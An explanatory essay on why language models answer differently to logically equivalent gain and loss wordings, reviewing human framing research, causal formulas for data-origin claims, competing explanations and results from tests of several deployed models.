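# Why language models are sensitive to framing, and how to test whether training data is the cause when the data is closed

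## What framing sensitivity is, and what it means to say that training data causes it

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers turn such programs into assistants that answer questions and give advice. Framing sensitivity is these models' tendency to answer differently when the same facts are worded differently.

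*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested framing sensitivity with an outbreak that threatens 600 people. The model had to choose between a safe response plan with a certain result and a risky one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the safe plan was described as "200 people are saved for certain", OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose it in 88 of 90 runs. When the prompt used the loss wording, "400 people will die for certain", and reworded the gamble to match, the same model chose the safe plan in 40 of 90 runs. In these runs, the model first read two to four short notes about the plans, which it picked from the same set under both wordings. In runs without notes, across four topics that also included money, equipment and forest, the six models chose the safe option 27 to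 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording.

A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a change in wording that leaves the relevant facts the same. Two wordings are equivalent frames if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, like "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of not succeeding". *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes frames in communication, the words a speaker uses, from frames in thought, a person's understanding of the situation. Tests of language models vary frames in communication, because the tester controls the words and sees only the answer.

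### The human benchmark

The outbreak scenario closely resembles the best-known framing experiment on people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the sure option over the gamble. A second group of 155 read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Under the sure option 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the sure option.

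Both options leave 200 people alive on average in both versions, so a difference in expected survivors cannot explain the 50-point drop. The drop conflicts with what Druckman calls preference invariance, the requirement that a preference not depend on arbitrary features of how the question is phrased. Different students answered the two versions, so the result shows a difference between groups, not a change in any one person's choice. A tester can give the same language model both wordings in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them.

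### What counts as an equivalent frame

Strictly equivalent framings are harder to write than they seem. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and a reader can take it to mean "at least 200". "400 people will die" does state what happens to them. Chandramouli and Gernand raise a similar doubt about their own outbreak pair, so part of GPT-4o-mini's swing could be a response to a real difference in what the two sentences convey.

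*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses frames that match more closely than those in the disease problem. In one prompt, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The prompt says either that there is a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome or that there is a 40% chance that it will not. The two statements are logically equivalent. Across 240 scenarios, four probability levels and seven models, the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two frames in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases were reversals between yes and no. So the effect does not depend on the looser match between frames in the disease problem, although here framing mostly changed whether the model gave a definite answer.

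Negation can mislead in a similar way. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, phrased both as "They should" and as "They should not" do something. Someone who thinks the act is permissible but not required can coherently reject both statements, even though they look like exact opposites. This explained very little of the results, because human coders labelled 198 responses and found only one that called the act merely permissible. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, set a stricter standard, under which two frames are equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker uses.

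Several other effects of wording resemble framing effects but should be treated separately. The most common in politics is what Druckman calls emphasis framing, where the speaker stresses one consideration over another. People tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it means higher taxes. Those are different facts, so a person or model that weighs them differently hasn't made a logical mistake. By contrast, "5% unemployment" and "95% employment" state the same fact. Some cases are harder to classify. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman counts such results as equivalency effects only if the researcher can establish that the two wordings mean the same thing.

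A plain paraphrase keeps both the facts and the side of the outcome that the sentence names, as when "200 people are saved for certain" becomes "200 people will definitely be saved". If a model changes its answer after such a paraphrase, the change shows sensitivity to wording in general, not to gain and loss. Good studies measure both kinds of sensitivity. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote a sample of their prompts in a conversational style, the rate of changed recommendations between frames went from 36.8% to 34.2%. But in Chandramouli and Gernand's study, the size of the framing gap without notes varied by 7 to 50 points between the original text and two paraphrases, depending on the model. One set of sentences may therefore be fairly safe evidence for the direction of a framing effect, but not for its size.

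Framing sensitivity also differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user's opinion. If a user writes "I am fairly sure this treatment is a bad idea" before asking for advice, and the model advises against the treatment, it may be following the user's opinion. A framing test has to keep such opinions out of the prompts or include the same opinion in both.

### How a model is trained, and what outsiders can see

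Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this corpus as a mixture of sources such as books, code and forums, and notes that curation changes the mixture, possibly in ways nobody intended. For instance, a filter against toxic text may remove a disproportionate amount of writing in dialect. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

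Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with suitable answers. Next comes preference learning, in which annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. GPT-4o-mini and the other five models in the outbreak test are chat models, so their answers reflect all these stages.

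How much of this an outsider can examine depends on what the developer releases. Users can reach a closed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, only through the developer's service or a partner's. For an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so anyone with enough hardware can run it or train it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training details. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that developers of open-weight models commonly leave out details such as the pretraining data mix. So open-weight models, too, usually have a closed corpus, meaning training text that the developer neither publishes nor lets outsiders search.

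### The data-origin claim

One result from the outbreak test shows how the question about training data arises. With notes to read, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in at least 89 of 90 runs in seven of the eight scenario versions. In the eighth, which described the outbreak in terms of deaths, it did so in 66 of 90. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The model may be responding to a familiar pattern from its training data, since the scenario resembles the widely published disease problem, or it may be responding to the explicit mention of deaths.

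The first of these is a data-origin claim, meaning a claim that a model would show less of a behaviour, or none, if certain training text had been absent or different. Here the counterfactual is a hypothetical second GPT-4.1 that differs from the real one only in that its training corpus contains no retellings of the disease problem. If the claim is right, the second model would choose the safe plan at more similar rates under the two wordings. If only the mention of deaths matters, and the model would have learned to respond to it from other text anyway, the second model would behave like the first.

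König and colleagues give this kind of question a formula. The treatment effect of a change to the way a model is trained is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ (psi) is the training recipe, which is everything the developer controls: the architecture, the training text and the settings. In the example, it is the recipe for GPT-4.1. The treatment a is the change whose effect is in question, such as replacing every retelling of the disease problem with unrelated text of the same length. The outcome y is what the researcher measures, here the framing gap on the outbreak pair, which is the percentage of safe choices under the "saved" wording minus the percentage under the "die" wording. y(a) is the gap in a model trained with the change, and y(∅) is the gap in a model trained without it. E is the average over the random variation that remains between training runs, and τ (tau) is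 the difference between the average of y(a) and the average of y(∅).

GPT-4.1 chose the safe plan in all 90 runs under the first wording and in 66 of 90 under the second, a gap of about 27 points. If, for illustration, this were also the average gap for models trained with its recipe, and models trained without the retellings averaged 7 points, the treatment effect would be −20 points. Something else would have to explain the remaining 7. An effect of zero would be evidence against the retellings as the cause, but other training text could still be responsible. The cause might be a much more diffuse pattern, a frame-conclusion association, which is how much more often a given conclusion follows one wording than its equivalent in a body of text. Testing that would require a different treatment, one that evened out the association throughout the corpus.

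The formula defines the effect for one training recipe, so the same text could matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in another. A large effect also doesn't make the data the only cause, because a different architecture or post-training method might have produced a smaller gap from the same text.

### Why outsiders cannot run the experiment

In the ideal experiment, as König and colleagues describe it, researchers train many models with the change and many without it, then compare the average outcomes. An outsider who wanted to do this for GPT-4.1 would need the corpus to find and replace the passages, the rest of the recipe to hold it fixed, and enough computing power to train a frontier model many times, when a single run takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. Using an open-weight model solves none of these problems, because the weights do not come with the training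 text.

The expense of retraining would also stop most developers. According to Frauen and colleagues, fully retraining a model for every candidate mixture of data is often infeasible, so developers rely on rules of thumb and small-scale trials. People outside the developer, who lack the corpus and training recipe, have to use substitutes such as smaller models, further training of a finished model, or comparisons between existing models, and each substitute rests on its own assumptions.

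### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort those assumptions with a scheme from the social sciences, which distinguishes four kinds of validity.

Statistical validity is the reliability of an estimate made from a finite and noisy sample. Models can answer the same prompt differently when it is repeated, so one pair of differing answers is weak evidence of a framing effect. Zhang and colleagues measured this noise by repeating prompts. Answers to the same frame disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite frames disagreed in 34.3%, which puts the framing effect well beyond chance variation for the models they tested. Their result does not show how much the gap would vary between two training runs of the same recipe, which matters because the treatment effect is defined over training runs.

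Internal validity is the extent to which a reliable difference reflects a causal effect. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation between frames in 63.3% of cases and the later GPT-5 in 33.4%. Better training data could explain the lower rate, but so could changes in architecture or post-training, which also differ between models released at different times. Release date is therefore a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can produce a misleading association between them.

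A real effect has external validity if it also holds for the training recipe of interest. Deleting loss-worded text might remove the framing gap in a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but have no effect in a model the size of GPT-4.1.

Construct validity is the extent to which the treatment and the outcome, as implemented, match the question. Fine-tuning a finished chat model on stories about lives lost is a different treatment from including those stories in the pretraining corpus. The outcome measure can also mislead. In the outbreak study, GPT-4.1's gap over all four topics fell from 62 points to 4 with four notes, but Chandramouli and Gernand accept that part of the fall may reflect added caution. Most of the notes counted against the gamble, and the model already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so anything that made it more cautious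 could only narrow the gap. A change to the training data that made a model more cautious in general would have the same effect, and could be mistaken for a reduction in framing sensitivity.

### Two claims under one name

"Training data" includes the pretraining corpus and the example answers and preference judgements used in post-training. These are different treatments in the formula, and their effects may differ. One data-origin claim is that GPT-4.1's gap would shrink if its pretraining corpus lacked the disease problem. Another is that the gap would shrink if annotators had rewarded different answers. The second seems plausible because annotators are often people, and people show the effect themselves. Both claims could be true of the same model, and post-training could also strengthen or hide a tendency from pretraining.

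The claim that training data causes framing sensitivity is at least two claims, one about pretraining data and one about post-training data, and a test that supports one may provide no evidence for or against the other. A search of web text, however thorough, cannot show what annotators preferred, and published instruction data does not reveal what is in the pretraining corpus.

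## Explanations of framing effects and what each predicts

A language model could acquire framing sensitivity from its pretraining text by imitating people's framing bias, by learning what a writer's choice of wording reveals, or by absorbing the associations of particular words and numbers. Post-training could also produce it by teaching the model to be cautious or to defer to cues in the prompt. Some of the apparent effect could come from the test itself, through the answer format, the order of the options or random variation. Several of these sources can contribute to one model's framing gap, so evidence for one explanation does not rule out the others.

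### Imitation of human bias

People choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and some of them write about their choices in forum posts, medical advice and reviews. There, they recommend a treatment more often after citing its survival rate than after citing the matching mortality rate. A model trained to predict this text learns the pattern, so it is more likely to recommend a treatment when a user describes it by its survival rate than by its mortality rate.

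A narrower version of this explanation is that models learn the effect only from published experiments. Textbooks retell the disease problem along with its results, so a model could learn to associate the sure option with "saved" and the gamble with "die".

The best argument for imitation is the direction of the effect. Next-word prediction doesn't require a model to prefer certainty among gains and risk among losses, yet all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested shifted that way, as people usually do. Memorised retellings of the disease problem are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Without notes, every model had a gap of at least 23 points even in the half of the test where the loss-worded scenarios were about a storm and a wildfire. But those scenarios keep the disease problem's 600 units and certain loss of 400, so they are not entirely unfamiliar.

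The imitation explanation also requires that text reflect people's biased choices. Retellings of the disease problem often show both versions side by side and explain the result as a bias, so a model could learn from them to give the same answer to both versions.

### Frames as evidence about the writer

A writer who reports a survival rate could have reported the mortality rate instead, and probably had a reason for the choice. If that reason is related to how good the treatment is, the wording is evidence about the treatment. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. They developed the idea for human speakers and listeners, but it applies to anything that predicts text.

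Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a short proof. Let C be a condition that matters to the decision, such as the speaker thinking well of the treatment. Suppose that speakers choose frame A over frame B more often when C holds than when it does not:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

So someone who hears frame A should think C more likely than someone who hears frame B. Sher and McKenzie argue that this holds even though A and B are logically equivalent and support the same conclusions, because the listener also learns which one the speaker said. "The speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B", so the two can support different conclusions.

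Their experiments show that people tend to describe a result by naming the outcome that was more common than they expected. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. A doctor who quotes a mortality rate therefore gives some evidence that mortality is unusually high.

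Listeners are sensitive to this. In another experiment, each participant had a full glass and an empty one, and the experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Questionnaires afterwards indicated that they did not know what the experiment was testing.

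A speaker's choice of frame depends on their opinion as well as on what they consider normal. Sher and McKenzie had people read about a research team described as either outstanding or hopeless, with the same project success rate in both versions. People were much more likely to describe the outstanding team by its success rate and the hopeless one by its failure rate. Sher and McKenzie describe the choice of a favourable frame as a kind of implicit recommendation.

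A formal model from linguistics makes the inference explicit. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes it in three layers. A literal listener takes a sentence to be true and infers nothing more. A speaker tends to choose the sentences that are most useful to convey the situation. A pragmatic listener then works backwards from the sentence to the situation:

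P(s | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | s) × P(s)

Here u is the sentence, s is a possible state of the world, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A literal listener learns the same thing from two equivalent frames, so a speaker who cares only about informing that listener has no reason to prefer either, and the choice of frame leaks no information. A speaker's choice leaks information only if it also depends on what is normal or on which option they favour, as it did for the participants with the dice and the research teams.

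None of this shows that the inference causes framing effects in people. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether it does by splitting the process between two people. The first read that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60%" and estimated what percentage of shots a typical player makes. The average estimates were 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed". The second person saw the player described in both ways at once, together with the first person's estimate, and rated his value to the team. Although everyone in the second group read the same description, those whose partner had seen "made" gave higher ratings, 5.50 against 4.46 on a ten-point scale. This effect was 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary framing effect, but the two did not differ significantly.

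In a second experiment, the framing effect on ratings of a basketball player was an estimated 2.27 points among people who knew least about basketball and 0.56 among those who knew most. Participants' basketball knowledge did not change a framing effect about a medical treatment. Someone who already knows what is normal has less to learn from the speaker's wording. The pattern held only for women, because the men showed no basketball framing effect at any level of knowledge.

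A language model can use the same regularity without representing a speaker. Writers choose their wording partly according to their view, so wording and conclusion are correlated in the corpus, and a model that uses the wording predicts the conclusion better. This is the best argument for the information explanation, because it doesn't require any human bias in the data.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 texts discuss treatments with the same survival rate, and half of them recommend the treatment. Writers use "90% survive" in 70% of the texts that recommend it and 30% of the texts that do not, and they use "10% die" in the rest. Then 350 of the 500 texts with "90% survive" recommend the treatment, compared with 150 of the 500 texts with "10% die".

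Given "90% survive", an accurate predictor should therefore assign a probability of 350/500, or 70%, to a recommendation. Given "10% die", it should assign a probability of 150/500, or 30%. If the model answers at the rates it predicts, it shows a framing effect of 40 percentage points without any faulty reasoning.

Next-word training rewards a model for using the wording to predict the conclusion. The penalty in training is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual text. For the conclusion, the average penalty is 1 bit if the model does not use the wording and about 0.88 bits if it does.

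The same writers' habits can produce a large framing effect, a small one or none, depending on what share of the texts recommend the treatment and how the model picks its answer. If 90% of the texts recommended the treatment and the habits stayed the same, the two rates would be about 95% and 79%, a gap of only 16 points. In the original example, a model that always gives the more likely answer would recommend the treatment every time under one frame and never under the other. In the 90% version, it would recommend the treatment every time under both frames.

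One of Sher and McKenzie's experiments measured how people's descriptions of the disease problem varied with their preferences. Participants read both options, including the numbers who would be saved and the numbers who would die, and said which programme they preferred. They then described the options for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If half of all writers preferred each option, a reader who saw "saved" should put the probability that the writer favoured the sure option at 63%, and a reader who saw "die" should put it at 27%, a gap of 36 points from writers' habits alone.

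Sher and McKenzie treat this result as preliminary and say they do not know whether leakage is important in risky choices. Their participants mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and lives lost, while each version of the standard problem uses only one of these wordings for both options. The arithmetic shows only that leakage could be large enough to matter.

The counts in the example could also have come about in two ways. The writers may have seen a survival figure first and let it sway them, so that the text records a bias. Or they may have reached a view first and chosen the figure to suit it, which would mean the wording carries information. Next-word training uses the same counts either way, so the resulting models could differ only if the surrounding text differed. For instance, if the wording matters because it hints at what is normal, its influence should fade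 in texts that state the typical survival rate. A tester could check whether framing has less influence on a model when both prompts include the typical rate.

### Is such an effect an error?

According to the reference entry *Framing Effects*, researchers commonly take framing effects as evidence that human decision making is incoherent. When a model gives advice, there is a strong case for calling the 40-point effect an error. A patient who copies "10% die" from a leaflet did not choose those words, and the treatment would be no better if the leaflet said "90% survive". In a framing test, the researcher writes both prompts, so the wording gives no information about the treatment.

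Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect need not be an error when the two frames carry different information. In the example, a predictor that ignored the wording would be ignoring evidence.

People seem to adjust to whether a frame is informative. Leong (2018) reports that when speakers and listeners competed, speakers stopped choosing frames by what was normal and listeners stopped drawing inferences from them. A good adviser would make a similar adjustment. The 40-point effect is therefore a correct prediction of how a document continues, but it is a mistake when advising someone whose wording has nothing to do with the merits of the treatment. The effect can be rational and still come from the training data, because a model trained on text without the association would not show it.

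### Associations of words and numbers

Wording could also influence an answer through the associations words carry, even if nobody chose them for a reason. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise the traditional account, in which people prefer beef described as "75% lean" to beef described as "25% fat" because "lean" evokes better associations. Words such as "die", "lost" and "fail" appear near unfavourable judgements in all kinds of text, so a language model could similarly learn to predict such judgements after them. One of these words in a prompt would then make a negative answer more likely, even if the prompt also implies the good outcome.

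Under this explanation, the model only has to learn what usually surrounds a word, not how doctors write about treatments. The explanation also accounts for some results that depend on particular words. With notes to read, GPT-4o, like GPT-4.1, chose the safe option less often when the outbreak prompt mentioned deaths. It did so in 59 of 90 runs (65.6%), compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario, including losses of equipment and forest. A strongly negative word could explain that difference, but so could familiarity with the disease problem.

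Risky choices are also hard to explain this way. Under loss wording, the sure option and the gamble both mention bad outcomes, so a general aversion to "die" does not favour either. The explanation works only if "die" has a stronger effect next to "for certain" than next to a probability.

Numbers may have associations too. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to rate the risk of each action from 1 to 5. When an action had a 20% chance of success, the loss frame described it as having an 80% chance of not succeeding, which added a negation and replaced a small number with a large one. The rating rose most, by 0.54 points on average, in this case, where the largest number was next to the bad outcome. When the chance of success was 80%, the loss frame mentioned a 20% chance of failure, and the rating rose by 0.11.

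That pattern is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that the models overlooked the word "not". A model that overlooked it would read "80% chance of not succeeding" as an 80% chance of success and rate the risk lower, not higher.

Smaller models may well overlook the "not" in "should not". Elkins and Chun tested four models with between one and four billion parameters, and these agreed 24% of the time that people "should" take the proposed action. A model that ignored "not" would also agree 24% of the time that people "should not" take it, and disagree 76% of the time. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, and on that measure support rose to 77%, very close to the 76% expected if the models ignored "not". The figures would be the same if the models tended to disagree with whatever the prompt proposed.

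Negative wording can also affect social bias. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) asked models questions about two social groups where the text did not contain enough information to answer. Across eight models, answers followed stereotypes about twice as strongly when the question was worded negatively. They compare this to a person's quick, intuitive reaction to surface cues. The comparison fits the association explanation, but imitation could also explain the result, since people may voice stereotypes more often in negative terms.

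### Caution and deference from post-training

Imitation, information and association can all arise from pretraining text, but framing effects can also come from post-training, which uses other data. Suppose annotators comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that takes a danger seriously when the user has mentioned it. Preference learning would then make warnings more likely after words such as "fail" or "die". The model would give more cautious advice under the loss frame because that frame names the danger, whatever its pretraining text contained.

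The best argument for this is that framing often changes how far a model commits to an answer, which developers deliberately shape in post-training. When framing changed a recommendation in Zhang and colleagues' study, the two most common changes from the gain frame to the loss frame were both towards caution. The most common was from "uncertain" to "no", and the next was from "yes" to "uncertain".

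A finding by Lim and colleagues also fits this explanation. They rewrote prompts that invite stereotypes to give them the opposite slant, then counted harmful responses to both versions. All eight models gave harmful responses more often to the positively worded prompts. For the smallest Llama model, the rates were 8.8% under positive wording and 3.5% under negative wording. We would expect this result if safety training taught models to decline requests that sound hostile, but not if negative words generally led to negative answers.

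But caution does not easily explain the outbreak test, where loss wording made models choose the safe option less often. Post-training could still explain this result if it made models reluctant to endorse an option that states that people will certainly die, even when the alternative is riskier. That is possible, but such reluctance is different from avoiding risk.

Post-training could also teach models to defer to the user. If annotators reward answers that accept the user's framing, the model may treat the frame as a hint about which answer the user expects. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models follow a hint within a question. In one case, a person wanted to bring a small-claims action against a chain store. The correct category was "courts", and the questions included "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" In the paper's illustration,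 the model answers yes to both. Across nine open models, average accuracy was often good even when there were almost no cases in which the model answered every version of the question correctly.

Kim and colleagues distinguish reasoning from an assumption built into the question from sycophancy, because the user expresses no opinion and applies no pressure. Their comparison does not show whether the behavior comes from post-training. Ordinary writers may also ask "Is this a consumer question?" mainly when the answer is yes, and a model could have learned that pattern in pretraining.

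Post-training might also reduce framing sensitivity. Chandramouli and Gernand cite work by Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that conversational models were sensitive to gain-loss framing, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were largely insensitive. The two types differ partly in their post-training, but reasoning models also differ in how much text they generate before answering, so post-training may not explain the result. Even if post-training does reduce framing sensitivity, that would not show that it caused the sensitivity in the first place.

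### Answer format, option order and chance

The remaining explanation is that the test itself causes framing effects. A model may favour whichever option comes first, or the letter A. It may have almost no preference between two options, so that a trivial change decides a forced choice. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so two answers can differ by chance. This explanation is worth taking seriously because researchers have found that changing the formatting of a prompt without changing its meaning can have a large effect on performance.

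Good experimental designs can rule out much of the effect of option order and random variation. Chandramouli and Gernand put the safe option first or second at random in every run, so a preference for one position could not by itself produce a gap between frames in a consistent direction. Zhang and colleagues found far more disagreement between frames than between repetitions of one prompt. Elkins and Chun removed the random choice of words by making models always pick the most likely next word, and sensitivity to framing did not fall.

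Format still affects how large an effect appears. Elkins and Chun had human coders read a sample of answers and found that the agree-or-disagree score overstated real endorsement by 38%, because it had no category for hedged answers or abstentions. In 13% of the sample, the model's reasons contradicted its stated decision. A format that allows "uncertain" can record a small shift that a choice between A and B would either hide or show as a complete reversal. Format therefore explains why studies disagree about the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain well why the effect exists.

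### How the predictions differ

Testing base models is one of the clearest ways to distinguish pretraining text from annotators' preferences as the source of framing sensitivity. A base model should already show the sensitivity if it comes from pretraining text, but should show little of it if it comes from annotators' preferences. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because developers may use overlapping web text for pretraining and similar methods for post-training.

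Checking which feature of human text a model's gap follows can help to separate the pretraining explanations. Information and imitation both predict that the gap will follow the association between frames and conclusions in texts about similar decisions. Word association predicts that it will follow the general tone of the words, including their use on unrelated topics.

Most of the explanations predict that restating the probability in a standard form will reduce framing effects. When Zhang and colleagues' prompts gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure in one standard form, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. This counts against random variation as the main cause of the changes, but it does little to separate the other explanations, because they all depend on one-sided wording, which the standard form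 removes.

A second version of the test kept the one-sided wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them. Recommendations still changed in 22.8% of cases, so prompting a model to notice that two frames are equivalent is evidently not enough to remove the framing effect. This would be expected if the wording carries information or associations, because calculating the second probability from the first removes neither.

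Editing the training text would best separate the explanations, because each implies a different edit. Balancing the recommendations that follow each frame should shrink a framing gap caused by imitation or information, but it would leave most of a word's associations unchanged, because those come from the whole corpus.

| Explanation | Base models | Agreement between models | Resemblance to human text | Restating the probability in a standard form | Editing the training text |
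|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human bias | Show the effect, in the same direction as people | High where corpora overlap | Close, especially in texts where people react to a frame | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks after removal or balancing of biased judgements |
| Information in the writer's choice of frame | Show the effect | High where writers share the same habits | Close to the frame-conclusion association, even if the writers are unbiased | Gap shrinks, because the wording no longer favours one side | Gap shrinks when each conclusion follows both frames equally often |
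| Associations of words and numbers | Show the effect | High for strongly negative words, lower for negation | Follows the tone of words across all topics | Gap shrinks, because good and bad outcomes both appear with their numbers | Small change from edits to one topic, larger change from edits across the corpus |
| Caution or deference from post-training | Show little or no effect | High only where post-training is similar | Weak for pretraining text, closer for annotators' preferences | Gap shrinks if the cue disappears | Small change from edits to pretraining text, large change from edits to post-training data |
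| Answer format, option order or chance | Vary with the format of the test | Low once the order of options is random | None expected | Little change if the answer format stays the same | Little or no change |

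## Tests of deployed models and what agreement between them shows

Anyone can test a deployed chat model by sending it two wordings of the same question, so most of the evidence about framing comes from such tests. Models from different developers usually shift their answers in the same direction. Their overlapping web training text could cause this, but so could other things the models have in common.

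### Gain and loss wording in seven models

Zhang and colleagues built their test from 240 decisions, 60 each in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. They selected and refined these from 288 candidates drafted by GPT-5. They used a template to give each decision four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and to state each probability in three ways, which made 2,880 prompts. The gain wording gives the chance that the action will lead to a good outcome, and the loss wording gives the chance that it will not. Zhang and colleagues call the third wording neutral ("The estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%"), but it also names the good outcome, so their main comparison is between gain and loss. Two annotators checked that the gain and loss versions of each decision described the same facts.

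Seven models received every prompt, each in a separate conversation. They had to recommend yes, no or uncertain, and rate from 1 to 5 the risk of the action, their confidence in the recommendation, and how strongly their answer supported a concrete course of action. The analysis used 6,644 groups, each containing one model's valid answers to all three wordings of one decision at one probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 groups (32.4%).

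In 1,301 of those groups, the model went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These make up 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was nearly always less favourable under loss wording. Only 42 groups, or 0.63%, reversed between yes and no.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Average rise in risk rating under loss wording |
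|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.115 |

All seven models rated the action as riskier under loss wording, but the largest rise was more than ten times the smallest. A larger rise did not always mean more changed recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation more often than GPT-4.1-mini, although its risk rating rose only a third as much. Whether a shift in risk rating changes a model's recommendation can depend on how close the model already was to switching.

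Three annotators read 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or wording had produced them. On a five-point scale, they rated the loss-frame responses as making the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guiding the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). So the shift also appears in the explanations users read, though the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

### Separating framing from random variation

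To measure random variation, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the decisions in a conversational style and gave each prompt three times to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For each decision and probability, a model gave three answers to the gain wording and three to the loss wording. This gives three pairs of answers within each wording and nine pairs across the two. Pairs across wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for pairs within one wording. If the wording had no effect, the two rates would be the same, so random variation accounts for only about a fifth of the disagreement between wordings.

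The comparison applies to temperature 0, the setting the researchers used, at which a model picks the most likely next word and its answers vary little. At a higher temperature, both rates would probably rise, and a tester would need more repeats to detect the same framing effect.

Rankings of models are less reliable than the overall effect. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often in both tests, but the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed. Gemini changed its recommendation more often than Claude on the full set of 240 decisions, but less often in the conversational test, where the rates were 56.5% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 32.0% for Claude and 14.1% for Gemini. The two tests used different decisions and phrasing, and either difference could have caused the reversal.

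Rewriting probabilities in a standard form that gives both numbers cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. This form turns both frames into the same sentence, so the model received the same prompt twice, and the 6.7% is a second measurement of random variation, like the one from repeats. An application could remove the framing effect by rewriting probabilities this way before the model reads them. But the drop does not show that models reason better when they have both numbers. To test that, both prompts would need to state both numbers and differ only in which comes first.

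Telling the model to work out both probabilities is a fairer test, because the two prompts still differ. This instruction cut the average rise in the risk rating by more than half, from 0.363 to 0.154. The result favours explanations in which wording acts as a cue that other information can partly outweigh.

### What the probability gradient adds

The rise in the risk rating was smaller when success was more likely. It was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20%, 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%.

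The rise in perceived risk differed across the four levels, which doesn't fit a negative word that adds a fixed amount. The figures also don't fit a tendency to read larger numbers as larger risks, whatever the numbers refer to. At an 80% chance of success, the loss frame contains the smaller number (a 20% chance of failure), but the risk rating still went up.

A better description is that naming the failure adds to the perceived risk roughly in proportion to its stated probability. The loss frames gave failure probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Dividing each rise in perceived risk by its stated probability gives 0.67, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.55, which are fairly close. Other rules could also fit these four averages over seven models, but a fixed penalty for negative wording is hard to reconcile with them.

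This pattern supports the association explanation if the association involves both a bad outcome and the number beside it, not just a negative word. It equally supports a version of the post-training explanation in which annotators rewarded warnings that matched the size of the danger mentioned.

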